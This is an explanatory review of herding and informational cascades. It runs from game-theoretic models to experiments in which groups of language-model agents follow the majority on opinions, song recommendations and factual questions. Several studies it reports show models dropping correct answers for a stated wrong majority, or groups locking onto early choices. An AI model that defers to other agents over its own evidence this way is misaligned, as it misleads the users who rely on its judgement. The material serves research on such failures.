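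One might expect the reward to rise steadily from 9.6 to nearly 10.2 as the signal improves. In fact, Poojary and Berry found that it climbs and then drops abruptly, several times over. Solving their equations gives these values:

| Signal quality u | Surplus of low signals that starts a herd | Total reward just above the bottom of the range | Total reward at the top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
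| 0.720 to 0.805 | 3 | 9.60 | 9.96 |
| 0.805 to 0.944 | 2 | 9.60 | 10.10 |
| 0.944 to 1 | 1 | 9.60 | 10.17 |

Improving the signal from 94% to 95% accuracy lowers the players' reward from 10.10 to 9.66. The accuracy has to reach about 99.3% before the reward returns to 10.10.

The drop occurs because players with a better signal herd sooner. At 94%, a single false low signal does no lasting damage, because the players keep to the split by type and the next signal will probably be high. At 95%, it ends learning permanently. If 80% of the players are matchers, the chance that they ever herd is 1/17, or 5.9%, just above u = 0.944, but only 1/17 squared, or 0.35%, at that value. Herding sooner does help in the 40% case, but it saves only 0.2 a round for about one round, and that case has a probability of only 15%.

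The reward falls to 9.60 each time because, just above each of these values of u, the herd starts when d is almost exactly 0.25. At that point the split by type would also have earned zero on average, so responding to the signal has gained the players nothing over ignoring it.

Cascades among players who choose one after another show a similar effect. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, consider buyers whose private signals are right 70% of the time, both for good products and for bad ones. The cascade is correct with probability 84%, which is higher than the 75% in the earlier example because an indifferent buyer here follows its own signal instead of tossing a coin. If the accuracy for bad products rises very slightly above 70%, the probability drops to about 75%. This happens because a purchase and an unfavourable signal no longer cancel exactly, so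 if the first buyer purchases, all later buyers do too.

### A different equilibrium in which learning continues

The permanent herd depends on the assumption that players toss fair coins. A player that expects to earn zero whatever it does has no reason to prefer a fair coin to any other rule. Poojary and Berry list all the equilibria at each belief. Below the threshold there are infinitely many, and nearly all of them depend on types. Tossing coins is also an equilibrium above the threshold, so the players could herd from the first round and never earn anything.

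If u = 0.95 and the first signal is low, d is about 23%. In one of the other equilibria, all the matchers then stay on A and about 1.6% of the avoiders join them. The expected share on A is one half, as it must be, but the true share is about 80% in one case and 41% in the other, so the next signal is as informative as the first. A high signal would return the players to their initial belief and to the split by type.

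If the players always use this equilibrium below the threshold, they never herd. Their total reward is about 10.13 at u = 0.94 and 10.14 at u = 0.95, so the drop disappears. A better signal can then never hurt them, because in each round they expect the larger of zero and the reward from the split by type, and more accurate beliefs cannot lower that amount on average. Poojary and Berry present their result as a property of one chosen equilibrium, so it should not be read as a general warning against accurate signals.

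It is harder to say which equilibrium real agents would use. Tossing a coin requires no calculation, but in the other equilibrium the avoiders must mix in exactly the right proportion.

### When a large finite population behaves like the limit

*Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics* (Iijima and Oyama, 2025) gives a condition under which a large finite population with imperfect signals behaves almost like an infinite one. In the model, agents leave at random times and newcomers replace them. Each newcomer sees a noisy signal of the aggregate and makes one irreversible choice, taking into account what later arrivals will do.

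The condition is that a small change in the aggregate changes the probability of each signal only slightly. Random samples of other agents' choices meet this condition, as do counter readings with suitable random noise. Over any fixed period, the aggregate then stays close to the path the mean field model predicts, and the chance of a larger gap shrinks exponentially as the population grows. The same bound holds for every strategy and therefore for every equilibrium. Each agent's choice is also nearly optimal on the assumption that it influences nobody.

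When agents observe each other exactly, the condition is not met, and a single agent can matter however large the population is. Suppose that contributors to a public good get back slightly less than they put in. If newcomers contribute only when they see that everybody else does, one refusal stops all later contributions. The threat of this can keep everyone contributing in a population of any size, but it cannot work in a mean field game, where no one would notice a single refusal.

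Noise can also reduce the number of equilibria. Suppose that an agent's payoff from joining a market is the share of agents who have joined, and its payoff from staying out is a fixed amount c. With exact observation, this game can have many equilibria. Iijima and Oyama prove that if agents are patient, the noise is small and the population is large enough for that level of noise, only one remains, in which everyone joins if c is below one half and no one joins if c is above it. One half is the payoff from joining averaged over all shares from 0 to 1. A newcomer whose reading is close to a supposed tipping point cannot tell which side of it the population is on, and this uncertainty rules out the other equilibria. The theorem assumes identical agents, so it does not determine which product Vasal's players would settle on.

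The signal in Poojary and Berry's game does not meet the condition, because the probability of a high signal jumps from 1 − u to u when the share of players on A reaches one half. This probably matters little in their example, because the split by type puts 80% or 40% of the players on A, well away from the jump, and nobody learns from the signal during the herd.

### Leaderboards, samples and delayed counts

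None of these papers studies language models, so applying them to AI agents is a matter of inference.

A leaderboard that shows only which service is ahead has the same jump at one half. If the agents are almost evenly divided, a few calls can change what all of them see, and the mean field prediction may be poor even for thousands of agents. Because the agents share one display, a wrong reading also misleads all of them in the same round. In *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024), each player instead receives its own signals, with independent errors. If a registry gave every agent a separate noisy count, most of the errors would cancel across a large population.

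Someone might also try to move a leaderboard with fake calls, but this may not work as intended. Poojary and Berry (2020), in *Observational Learning with Fake Agents*, found that adding fake agents who push one action can sometimes make that outcome less likely.

If agents see a sample, its size matters. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2023), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, study random pairs who earn 1.2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they differ. Newcomers choose whatever would have done best against their sample:

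- Those who see one other agent copy it, so any division of the population persists.
- Those who see two choose A if at least one of them did, and the whole population ends up on A.
- Those who see three follow the majority of the three, so whichever action is ahead at the start wins.

*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) also allows for random errors in players' choices. As these errors become rare, small enough samples again lead players to the action that does better when the others are evenly split.

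Agents with different amounts of information can stay divided, although all of them would gain from agreeing. Suppose that 60% of newcomers see two other agents and 40% see the full count. Those who see the full count choose A only if at least 45.5% of the population is on A. If a third of the population is on A, they all choose B. Five ninths of the newcomers who see only two agents see at least one on A and choose A. These are one third of all newcomers (five ninths of 60%), so the share on A stays at one third. By the method Arigapudi and colleagues use, the population moves to this share from any starting share on A between zero and 45.5%.

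A delayed count is most harmful when agents want to avoid the crowd. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) simulates two service stations, each 100 minutes' travel from the customers. Each station can serve about one customer a minute, and slightly fewer than two customers a minute arrive in total. If every customer chooses the station whose queue is shorter at departure, they all head for the same one until the first of them get there, and then they all head for the other. The queues swing back and forth, and the average wait is nearly three times as long as it would be without the delay. Agents that want to match the majority would not cause such swings by acting on an old count, because they add to whichever majority they see.

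He and colleagues remove most of the swings by sending customers to each station roughly in proportion to its capacity and directing only a small extra fraction to the shorter queue. A program that assigns agents to forecast services could do the same, using the latest count for only a few of the calls.

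## Language models that state an opinion after seeing everyone else's

When a language model sees what the rest of a group thinks, it tends to side with the majority. A group of these models can hold an opinion for a long time even if its members would otherwise reject it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly nine models follow the majority. Their formula has the same form as the one for the choices of Vasal's players when those players make random errors, so their measurements can be converted into values of α. The conversion compares only behaviour, because the language models have nothing to gain from agreeing.

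### Fifty agents and a list of opinions

A group usually has 50 agents, all running the same model, and each supports one of two opinions. At each step, the experimenters pick one agent at random, show it a list of the other 49 with the opinion each supports, and ask it to choose which opinion to support. The prompt mentions no reward and does not ask for agreement. The agent doesn't see its own earlier answer and has no memory of previous steps. The other agents' names are random characters, and the names and the order of the list change every time.

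De Marzo and colleagues used 100 pairs of opinions. Most are political, such as globalism versus nationalism, and six are everyday preferences, such as cats versus dogs. They tested nine models and turned extended reasoning off, or down to its minimum, in the ones that offer it, so none reasoned at length before answering.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always moved towards self-identification when they started evenly divided. When only 30% of a group supported it at the start, some groups still moved to self-identification and others moved to biological sex classification. When 10% did, almost every group settled on biological sex classification. With renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model moved to renewable energy from every starting point. On the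 gender pair, groups running Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, never stayed stuck on the opinion that most agents held at the start.

The stuck groups meet Bikhchandani and Sharma's test for genuine herding, because the same model gives the opposite answer when the list is evenly divided. Their agreement therefore does not come only from sharing a model.

### Majority force and bias

Let m again be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent supports A is close to

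P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force β sets how steeply P rises with m, and at β = 0 the agent answers at random. The bias h is positive for a model that leans towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others.

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent that sees an even split supports A with probability 69%. If 40% of the others support A, the majority's influence against A cancels the agent's bias towards it, and the probability is 50%. If 10% support A, the probability is about 8%. A pure copier would never support A when less than half of the others did, and would always support it when more than half did.

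A large group settles when the agents' answers reproduce the division they see, which means m = tanh(β(m + h)). In the example, this equation has three solutions, with 99%, 28.5% and 6% of the group supporting A. The middle one is a tipping point. Groups that start above it settle at 99%, and groups that start below it settle at 6%, although every agent leans towards A. If h is 0.3 instead, the two lower solutions disappear and every group ends up supporting A.

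The boundary between these cases is the bias at which the two lower solutions merge. There, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) just touches the straight line m, so its slope β(1 − m²) equals 1 and the size of m is √(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias at which a group can be stuck:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − arctanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

If β is 1 or less, no group can get stuck. More than 60% of the opinion pairs had a bias below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (labelled "Gemini") and about 30% for GPT-5 mini (labelled "ChatGPT").

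To test the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues then chose 20 pairs at random for each of the nine models and ran ten groups on each pair, starting with about 95% of the agents holding the opinion the model leans against. Groups below the boundary mostly kept that majority, while those above it moved to the opinion the model favours. Since β and h describe how single agents answer, this result supports inferring group behaviour from individual answers.

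### How long a group of 50 stays stuck

The boundary is exact only for an infinite group. In a finite group, enough agents will eventually give the less likely answer at about the same time to push the group past its tipping point. If a round is one answer per agent, the fitted rule implies that at β = 2 and h = 0.2, a stuck group of 50 would take roughly a hundred rounds on average to break free, while a group of 500 would take billions.

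The prompt makes it harder for a group to abandon its majority opinion than the fitted rule implies. It names the two opinions only in the list of agents, so when the other 49 all support B, the prompt doesn't mention A. By the fitted rule, the group in the example would usually reach full agreement on B well before it abandoned B, and after that an agent could support A only by thinking of it unprompted. Some of the groups in the test may have kept their majority opinion for this reason. A registry that keeps listing a forecast service with no users would let agents return to it.

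Because there are two stable outcomes, the one a group settles on can depend on its history. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the removal, much as the agents in the forecast example stayed on service B after a one-hour failure of service A. On renewable energy, even 225 agents with a fixed opinion had no lasting effect.

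### Converting majority force and bias into α

Neither De Marzo and colleagues nor Vasal make the following conversion, but it takes only a few steps. In Vasal's game, a player of type x gets αx + (1 − α)m from choosing A and the negative of this from choosing B. Suppose the player chooses with some error, so that the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to λ times its payoff. The precision λ is 0 for a player who chooses at random and very large for one who almost always picks the better action. The probability of choosing A is then

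P = ½[1 + tanh(λ(αx + (1 − α)m))].

This is the rule fitted to the language models, with

β = λ(1 − α) and |h| = α/(1 − α), so that α = |h|/(1 + |h|).

A player who cares only about the current round would thus switch when the majority is as large as the bias. Economists have long used noisy choices of this kind. In *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, Brock and Durlauf (2001) showed that a population can have several equilibria when its members' wish to conform is strong enough. *Collective behaviours in the stock market* (2014) shows how Brock and Durlauf's payoffs lead to an equation of the same form as the one above.

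The table expresses the boundary as the largest weight an agent can put on its own preference while the group can still get stuck on an opinion that goes against that preference.

| Majority force β | Largest bias h | Largest α |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

As the noise vanishes, β grows without limit, the largest bias tends to 1, and the largest α tends to 1/2. The threshold found earlier for players whose preferences do not change with use is also 1/2. The two values match even though all the language models lean the same way and Vasal's players do not, because the earlier threshold does not depend on how many players dislike the herd's choice.

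Noise lowers the limit considerably. Random errors always leave a few agents on the opinion the group has abandoned, so the others never face a unanimous majority. At β = 2, a group can be stuck only if its members put at most about a fifth of the weight on their own preference.

The noise seems to come more from the list, whose names and order change each time, than from the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If temperature were the main source, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 would divide β by five, but De Marzo and colleagues found only minor changes when they tried this with two models. A registry that always listed its services in the same order would remove some of this noise, and agents might then respond to a majority more sharply than in the experiment.

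Temperature mattered more in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), which fitted a similar equation to small groups of agents that revise their answers over several rounds, with temperature as the noise. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents quickly agreed on portfolios heavily concentrated in American shares at temperatures below about 0.5, but did so less at higher temperatures. This study used a wider range of temperatures, up to 1.5, and different tasks and models, so both findings may be right.

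### Agents with no payoffs and no private types

An α obtained this way describes how agents behave but not what they gain. A herd can be good for its members in Vasal's game because agreement raises their payoffs. The opinion experiment has no payoffs, so it doesn't meet the second of the five conditions listed earlier, that payoffs rise with agreement. A fitted α of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that the group is better off agreeing.

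Without a payoff, agents may follow the majority because they take its answers as evidence. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) found signs of this on factual questions in *Herd Behavior*. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, showed it another agent's answer and asked again. The model switched in 48% of cases on average when the other agent gave the answer the model had ranked second, and in 29% when the other agent gave the one it had ranked last. The model switched most often when it had been unsure of its own answer and found the other agent's plausible.

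On a set of difficult science questions, the model also switched more often when the other agent was described as an expert in the subject (72% of cases) than when its expertise lay elsewhere (46%). An agent that copied by rule, or only to reach agreement, would have no reason to treat the two cases differently. However, treating the answers as evidence did not make the model right more often. On several of the factual tests, the second-ranked answer caused the most switching and also lowered accuracy. It is less clear what a majority could be evidence of when the question is one of preference, such as choosing between cats and dogs.

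The agents also don't plan ahead, since each gives one answer and keeps no record of it. This matters less than the missing payoffs, because planning can't help when nothing an agent does in the experiment changes its later bias.

A larger difference is that De Marzo and colleagues' agents have no private types. They share one model and therefore one bias, so each stuck group acts against a preference that all its members hold. The experiment does not test whether agents with opposite preferences, like Vasal's players, would end up agreeing.

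The S-shaped curve does not settle this either, because varied preferences can also produce it. Suppose each agent had a fixed preference and always chose the better option without error. If those preferences followed a bell-shaped logistic distribution with mean h, the share choosing A would follow exactly the fitted rule. For β = 2, the standard deviation of the preferences would be about 0.45. *Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (Gordon, Nadal and colleagues, 2007) gives the conditions for a population with fixed preferences and one with noisy choices to behave alike in the aggregate: the spread of preferences must match the noise, the noisy players must respond to the present situation without looking ahead, and the population must be infinite. Gordon and colleagues stress that the two equilibria still mean different things. With fixed preferences, the same agents dissent every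 time, whereas with noise, who dissents is random.

Using different models in one group would be the simplest way to add private types. Okawa compared groups of three identical agents with groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Across different strengths of bias, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones, so mixing weakened the agreement without removing it. Okawa's estimates for single models need more caution because they give the GPT models a negative tendency to conform, yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano reached biased agreement in the same paper.

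Mixed groups may contain less variety than the number of models suggests. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models are positively correlated across the 100 opinion pairs, most strongly between models from the same family. Agents from several companies could therefore lean the same way on many questions. They would probably divide more when choosing a forecast service, since the service that suits an agent depends on where its user is.

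### Whether the models recognise the experiment

Showing a language model other agents' opinions and then asking for its own resembles well-known studies of conformity, which are described in the model's training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviews 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models and argues that this familiarity makes many of their results unreliable. Given only the instructions of each simulation, six recent models correctly identified what it was about in 65% of cases overall and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence. In an earlier review of 39 papers with older models, the overall figure was 51%, so the problem may be growing as models improve.

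The same paper repeats the experiment of Cho and colleagues with GPT-4o mini on 2,152 questions. The original prompt states what the other agents chose, while in the new version the agent talks with them for four turns and has to work out their opinions from the conversation. Agents herded less in the new version, and the paper concludes that the original finding is probably a product of the method.

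The results support a weaker conclusion. The reported odds ratio is 1.54, so if the agents switched in 48% of cases when shown the stated answers, they would still switch in about 37% after a conversation. The new version also made the agents read more text and infer what the others thought, which they could misjudge. Any of these differences could reduce switching even if no model recognised the experiment.

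*The PIMMUR Principles* mainly concerns studies that use language models in place of people, and it does not repeat the opinion experiment of De Marzo and colleagues. The paper exempts research on how groups of machines behave from its principles. An agent that follows the majority because the situation reminds it of a psychology experiment has still followed the majority. The remaining objection is that a deployed agent may never see anything so similar to an experiment. It might come across a usage count while working on something else and pay little attention to it.

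De Marzo and colleagues partly address this concern by trying five wordings of the introduction. They presented the list as the opinions of other AI assistants, as the views of fellow assistants, as the results of a survey, as a group discussion the agent was joining, and with almost no explanation. The S-shaped curve appeared with every wording in all three models they tested. The values of β and h changed somewhat, which moved some opinion pairs across the boundary, so the percentages of pairs in which a group can be stuck depend partly on the wording.

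This shows that the result doesn't depend on a particular phrase. It doesn't answer the objection about recognition, because all five versions contain the same complete list and end with the same request. A better test would hide the information in an ordinary task, such as by showing the number of users beside each forecast service while the agent looks up tomorrow's weather.

How the others' answers are presented also affects how strongly agents follow them. Cho and colleagues compared five formats: a count for each answer, a percentage, a list of the agents behind each answer, each agent's answer separately, and separate answers with reasons. With counts and percentages, the model rarely switched when its own answer was in the majority but often did when it was in the minority. With the other three formats, it was less likely to switch whenever at least three agents agreed with it, even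 if more disagreed. Including reasons caused the most switching overall. Listing the disagreeing agents first also increased switching, which supports the idea that list order is one source of the noise.

### Whether larger groups follow the majority less

An earlier paper, *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), found that the majority force weakens as groups grow. It used nearly the same procedure, but with older models and meaningless opinions, the letters k and z. Because models can prefer one letter to another, the experimenters swapped the two at random during each run to cancel out any such preference. This corresponds to setting h and α to zero in the game, so only the majority distinguishes the options.

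In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as the group grew. Any β above 1 produces a lasting majority in a very large group, but by the paper's calculation, a group agrees completely within a reasonable time only if β is greater than about half the natural logarithm of its size. This threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Llama 3 70B fell below the threshold at about 30 agents, GPT-4o at about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo at about 1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above it at 1,000, the largest group tested.

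The 2026 paper found the opposite trend. Between 20 and 500 agents, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, and the bias tended to shrink. Both changes make it easier for a group to get stuck. However, De Marzo and colleagues tested this on only three models and three opinion pairs, and the two papers have no model in common. The earlier paper's prompts also describe the other agents as friends, unlike the later one's, and only one of the papers uses opinions that mean anything.

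*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) helps explain the difference by testing the 2025 prompt on six models. β fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but not for DeepSeek, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Since all six received the same prompt, differences between the models must account for at least part of the disagreement.

The older models had trouble only with narrow majorities. When 75% of the list supported one opinion, they followed it at every group size. GPT-4o's β no longer fell when Itkin added a sentence stating the number of supporters on each side. Itkin concludes that the decline comes from misreading a long list.

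That explanation is probably incomplete, because GPT-4o did not get worse with longer lists when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common. In the 2025 paper, list length also made little difference in simple counting tasks. These models seem able to identify a narrow majority when asked for it, but do not always do so when asked to choose an opinion to support.

The effect of group size also hints at why the models follow the majority. If an agent treated the others' opinions as independent pieces of evidence, each right 55% of the time, Bayes' rule would give a β of about 2 with 20 other agents. With 500 it would be about 50, because a majority of the same percentage would then provide 25 times as much evidence. None of the papers found a rise like that. The models respond mainly to the share of agents on each side, as Vasal's players do, and hardly at all to the number of agents.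 If they treat the others' opinions as evidence, they must be treating most of those opinions as repeats of one another.

The decline reported in the 2025 paper would do little to prevent herding among thousands of agents choosing between forecast services. A usage counter shows every agent the totals, and giving GPT-4o the totals was enough to remove the decline. Newer models follow a narrow majority even without the totals.

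## Language models that recommend songs after seeing popularity counts

The agents in the opinion experiments saw a list of every other agent's opinion. An agent choosing a forecast service is more likely to see a count of how many agents have already picked each option. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave language models such counts in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. The agents concentrated their recommendations on a few songs, and the first few dozen agents largely determined which ones.

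### Forty-eight songs and seventeen worlds

The design comes from Music Lab, an online experiment with human participants. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) describes how Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited more than 14,000 people to a site offering unfamiliar songs. Some visitors saw only the names of bands and songs. Others entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world offered the same songs and started with zero downloads, so large differences between worlds must come from chance differences in early downloads. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a random grid and then in a list sorted by downloads.

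Hashemi and colleagues replaced the visitors with language-model agents. They generated 48 new songs to reduce the risk that a model had been trained on them, and presented each as a title and about 150 words of lyrics, without sound. Each agent received a short description of a person, including age, gender, country and two favourite genres. The agent looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Every recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent began.

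For each of 13 models, the experimenters ran 17 worlds:

- One independent world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts.
- Eight worlds of 720 agents displayed the counts at both stages, with the titles in random order.
- Eight more worlds of 720 agents also sorted the titles by count, and the prompt mentioned this.

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

This set-up resembles the forecast registry more than the opinion lists did. The agents choose from a common set, all see the aggregate counts, and have different assigned tastes. But they gain nothing from agreeing, and each acts only once. The counts are also cumulative, so an early lead stays in the total permanently, whereas a counter of the previous hour's calls would drop it after an hour.

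### Divergence and unpredictability

A song's market share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Its share in the independent world measures how much it appeals to agents running that model when they see no counts.

The first measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the shares p in a world with counts to the shares q in the independent world:

D = Σ p log(p/q), summed over the songs.

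If the two sets of shares are identical, D is zero. Suppose there were only two songs, which split the recommendations evenly in the independent world and 90 to 10 in a world with counts. With natural logarithms, D would be 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. (Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every song, to avoid dividing by zero.)

Divergence can be large even if the counts push every world towards the same songs, so a large value doesn't show that chance decides the outcome. The second measure, unpredictability, compares the eight worlds with one another. It takes the absolute difference in a song's market share between two worlds and averages this over all 28 pairs of worlds, then over the 48 songs. Multiplying by 24, half the number of songs, gives the average fraction of one world's recommendations that would have to go to different songs to match another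 world's.

All 13 models diverged from their independent worlds. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people did when the counts appeared in random order, and about four times as far when the list was sorted. The second ratio is smaller because sorting raised the models' average divergence by roughly 65%, while the ratios imply that it almost quadrupled people's. With sorted lists, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far.

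Unpredictability was close to zero when agents saw no popularity counts. If the agents in one of these independent worlds are split randomly in half, only about 7% of one half's recommendations would have to change to match the other half's. With sorted lists, the figure is about 70% for the eight models that answer directly and about 37% for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. All 13 models were less predictable than people when the list was in random order, but three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people when it was sorted.

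### Early choices and self-correction

The table shows how well a song's appeal in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents predict its market share in the worlds with counts. Hashemi and colleagues compared the early share with the song's share among all later agents. The figures are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Counts shown: appeal | Counts shown: first 30 | Sorted list: appeal | Sorted list: first 30 |
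|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

The first 30 agents were a better predictor than appeal for every model when lists were sorted, and for every model except GPT-5 when only counts were shown. For Gemma 3 4B with sorted lists, the correlation was 0.998 for the first 30 agents and 0.118 for appeal. If the counts had no effect, such a small sample should predict worse than the 1,440 agents in the independent world. But every agent after the first could see the counts, so the 30 judgements were not independent, and a herd may already have formed by the thirtieth.

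A herd that starts on the wrong songs might still break up later. To test this, Hashemi and colleagues divided the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and checked which half agreed better with the independent ranking. The later half agreed better in 15 of 16 human worlds. In those worlds, the average rank correlation between downloads and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 with sorted lists. Among the models, some worlds moved towards the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change with sorted lists was close to zero. Correction might still occur in worlds with more than 720 agents.

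People may correct themselves because they judge a song on its merits once they hear it. In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the human data and found that popularity affected which songs people sampled but not whether they then downloaded them. A good song with few downloads could therefore catch up when people tried it. The language-model agents saw the counts again while reading the lyrics, and Hashemi and colleagues think the agents also judged popular songs more favourably. Hiding the counts while the agents read the lyrics would show whether seeing them at that point prevents correction.

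People don't fully correct misleading popularity counts either. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts gave songs false starting counts. Songs with high appeal eventually recovered, but *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) notes that popularity matched appeal less well than before and that people downloaded fewer songs overall.

### How far the human comparison holds

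People in Music Lab listened to as many songs as they liked and downloaded the ones they wanted. The agents read lyrics, always sampled four songs and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause.

People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, while most of the models chose almost equally from all 48 positions. Some of the human herding with sorted lists therefore probably came from where people looked. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that social influence need not make a market unpredictable, and finds little unpredictability when the site ranks songs by quality. Ranking by quality may work less well for language models because they herd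 on counts even when the order is random, so removing the counts is likely to matter more for them than changing the order.

The limit of four songs contributed to the herding, because a song that no agent selects can't gain a recommendation. When agents could select 12 songs, average divergence with sorted lists fell from 1.19 to 0.75, while unpredictability fell only from 0.024 to 0.020. Part of the drop in divergence follows directly from the higher limit, since an agent that must read 12 songs can't confine itself to the four most popular. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 slightly increased divergence, which is consistent with random choices weakening herding.

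All agents in a population used the same model, and they weren't rewarded for agreement or good judgement. The results therefore don't show what agents would do in a population that mixed models, or if they had something to gain or lose.

### Whether the agents' tastes still mattered

The two favourite genres in each agent's description are the closest thing here to a private type. A strict test for herding would check whether agents assigned jazz chose different songs from agents assigned metal, and whether that difference disappeared once agents could see the counts. Hashemi and colleagues report no such test in the main results or the appendix.

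The assigned tastes may have had little effect even without counts. The prompts give no genre for any song, so an agent had to guess it from a title such as "Asphalt Symphony" and, for the four songs it selected, from the lyrics. The agents' recommendations were also more concentrated than people's downloads when neither group saw counts. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs are equally popular and close to 1 when one song gets every recommendation or download, averaged 0.45 for the models and 0.19 for people. Agents running the same model seem to have preferred many of the same songs from the start.

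The experiment meets Bikhchandani and Sharma's test, which is whether knowing what others did changes the decision. Market shares differed widely between worlds when the agents saw the counts, and would have been nearly the same without them. It is unknown whether the agents stopped acting on their tastes or only gave them less weight. Researchers could find out from the existing data by comparing how well an agent's genres predict its choices with and without counts.

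### Why agents follow when agreement earns nothing

The simplest explanation is that agents treat the counts as evidence of quality. An agent that sees only 48 titles knows almost nothing about the songs, and a count suggests that others read the lyrics and liked them. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, worked out what happens when agents reason this way.

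Jain and Krishnamurthy's model works like the restaurant example, except that each private signal comes from a language model. Agents take turns judging the same question, such as whether a social media user spreads hate speech. Each agent uses a language model to turn a private piece of text into a simple signal, then combines that signal with a public belief, the probability implied by the earlier decisions. Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that the agents always end up in an informational cascade after a finite number of turns, even if each agent also sees the private signals of a fixed number of agents just before it.

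With two possible answers and signals that are right 80% of the time, agents act on their own signals only while the public belief is between 20% and 80%. If the public belief has reached 85%, a contrary signal lowers an agent's own estimate to 59%, so the agent still sides with the majority. If the signals were right 90% of the time, the same signal would lower the estimate to 39% and the agent would dissent.

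Jain and Krishnamurthy conclude that a more accurate language model delays herding. This holds when the agents start with a lopsided belief, as in the example, but not when they start undecided, because the first decision then moves the public belief exactly to the threshold, whatever the accuracy. If indifferent agents toss a coin, the chance that the first two agents fail to start a cascade is 16% at 80% accuracy and 9% at 90%. So when agents start undecided, more accurate signals make herding start sooner and make the herd more likely to be right.

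In the experiments, agents that began with a probability of at least 41% that a user was harmless settled on that verdict after a few observations, even for users who posted hate speech. The language model in these agents only reads the text, while a program written by the researchers applies Bayes' rule and picks the decision. The experiments therefore show what happens if agents treat decisions as evidence, but not whether language models do so unaided. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* provides better evidence on that point because its models weighed the advisers' verdicts themselves.

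Two further studies support this explanation. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open models questions that each had already answered correctly alone, but told them that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 23% of cases on MMLU (general knowledge), 55% on GPQA (hard science questions) and 71% on SimpleQA (isolated facts). They switched most often where they were least able to check the answer. Adding a one-line reason to the peers' answer made it slightly more persuasive, while adding a claim of certainty made it less persuasive.

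Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on choosing a word to complete a sentence. They asked each question 100 times, with and without invented participants who all picked the word the model chose less often. When the model had often written both words unprompted, adding ten participants raised the less frequent word's share of answers by 49 percentage points on average. The share did not change when the participants chose a word with a quite different meaning from the model's favourite. A model that only copied the majority would have followed the participants in both cases. Choosing between song titles is more like the first case, since little distinguishes one title from another.

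Evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and showed them seven participants who agreed on a wrong answer. Models adopted that answer in 16.4% of cases when the participants were also in Group Blue and in 4.2% when they were in Group Green, even though the labels had no bearing on who was likely to be right.

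### Whether more capable models follow less

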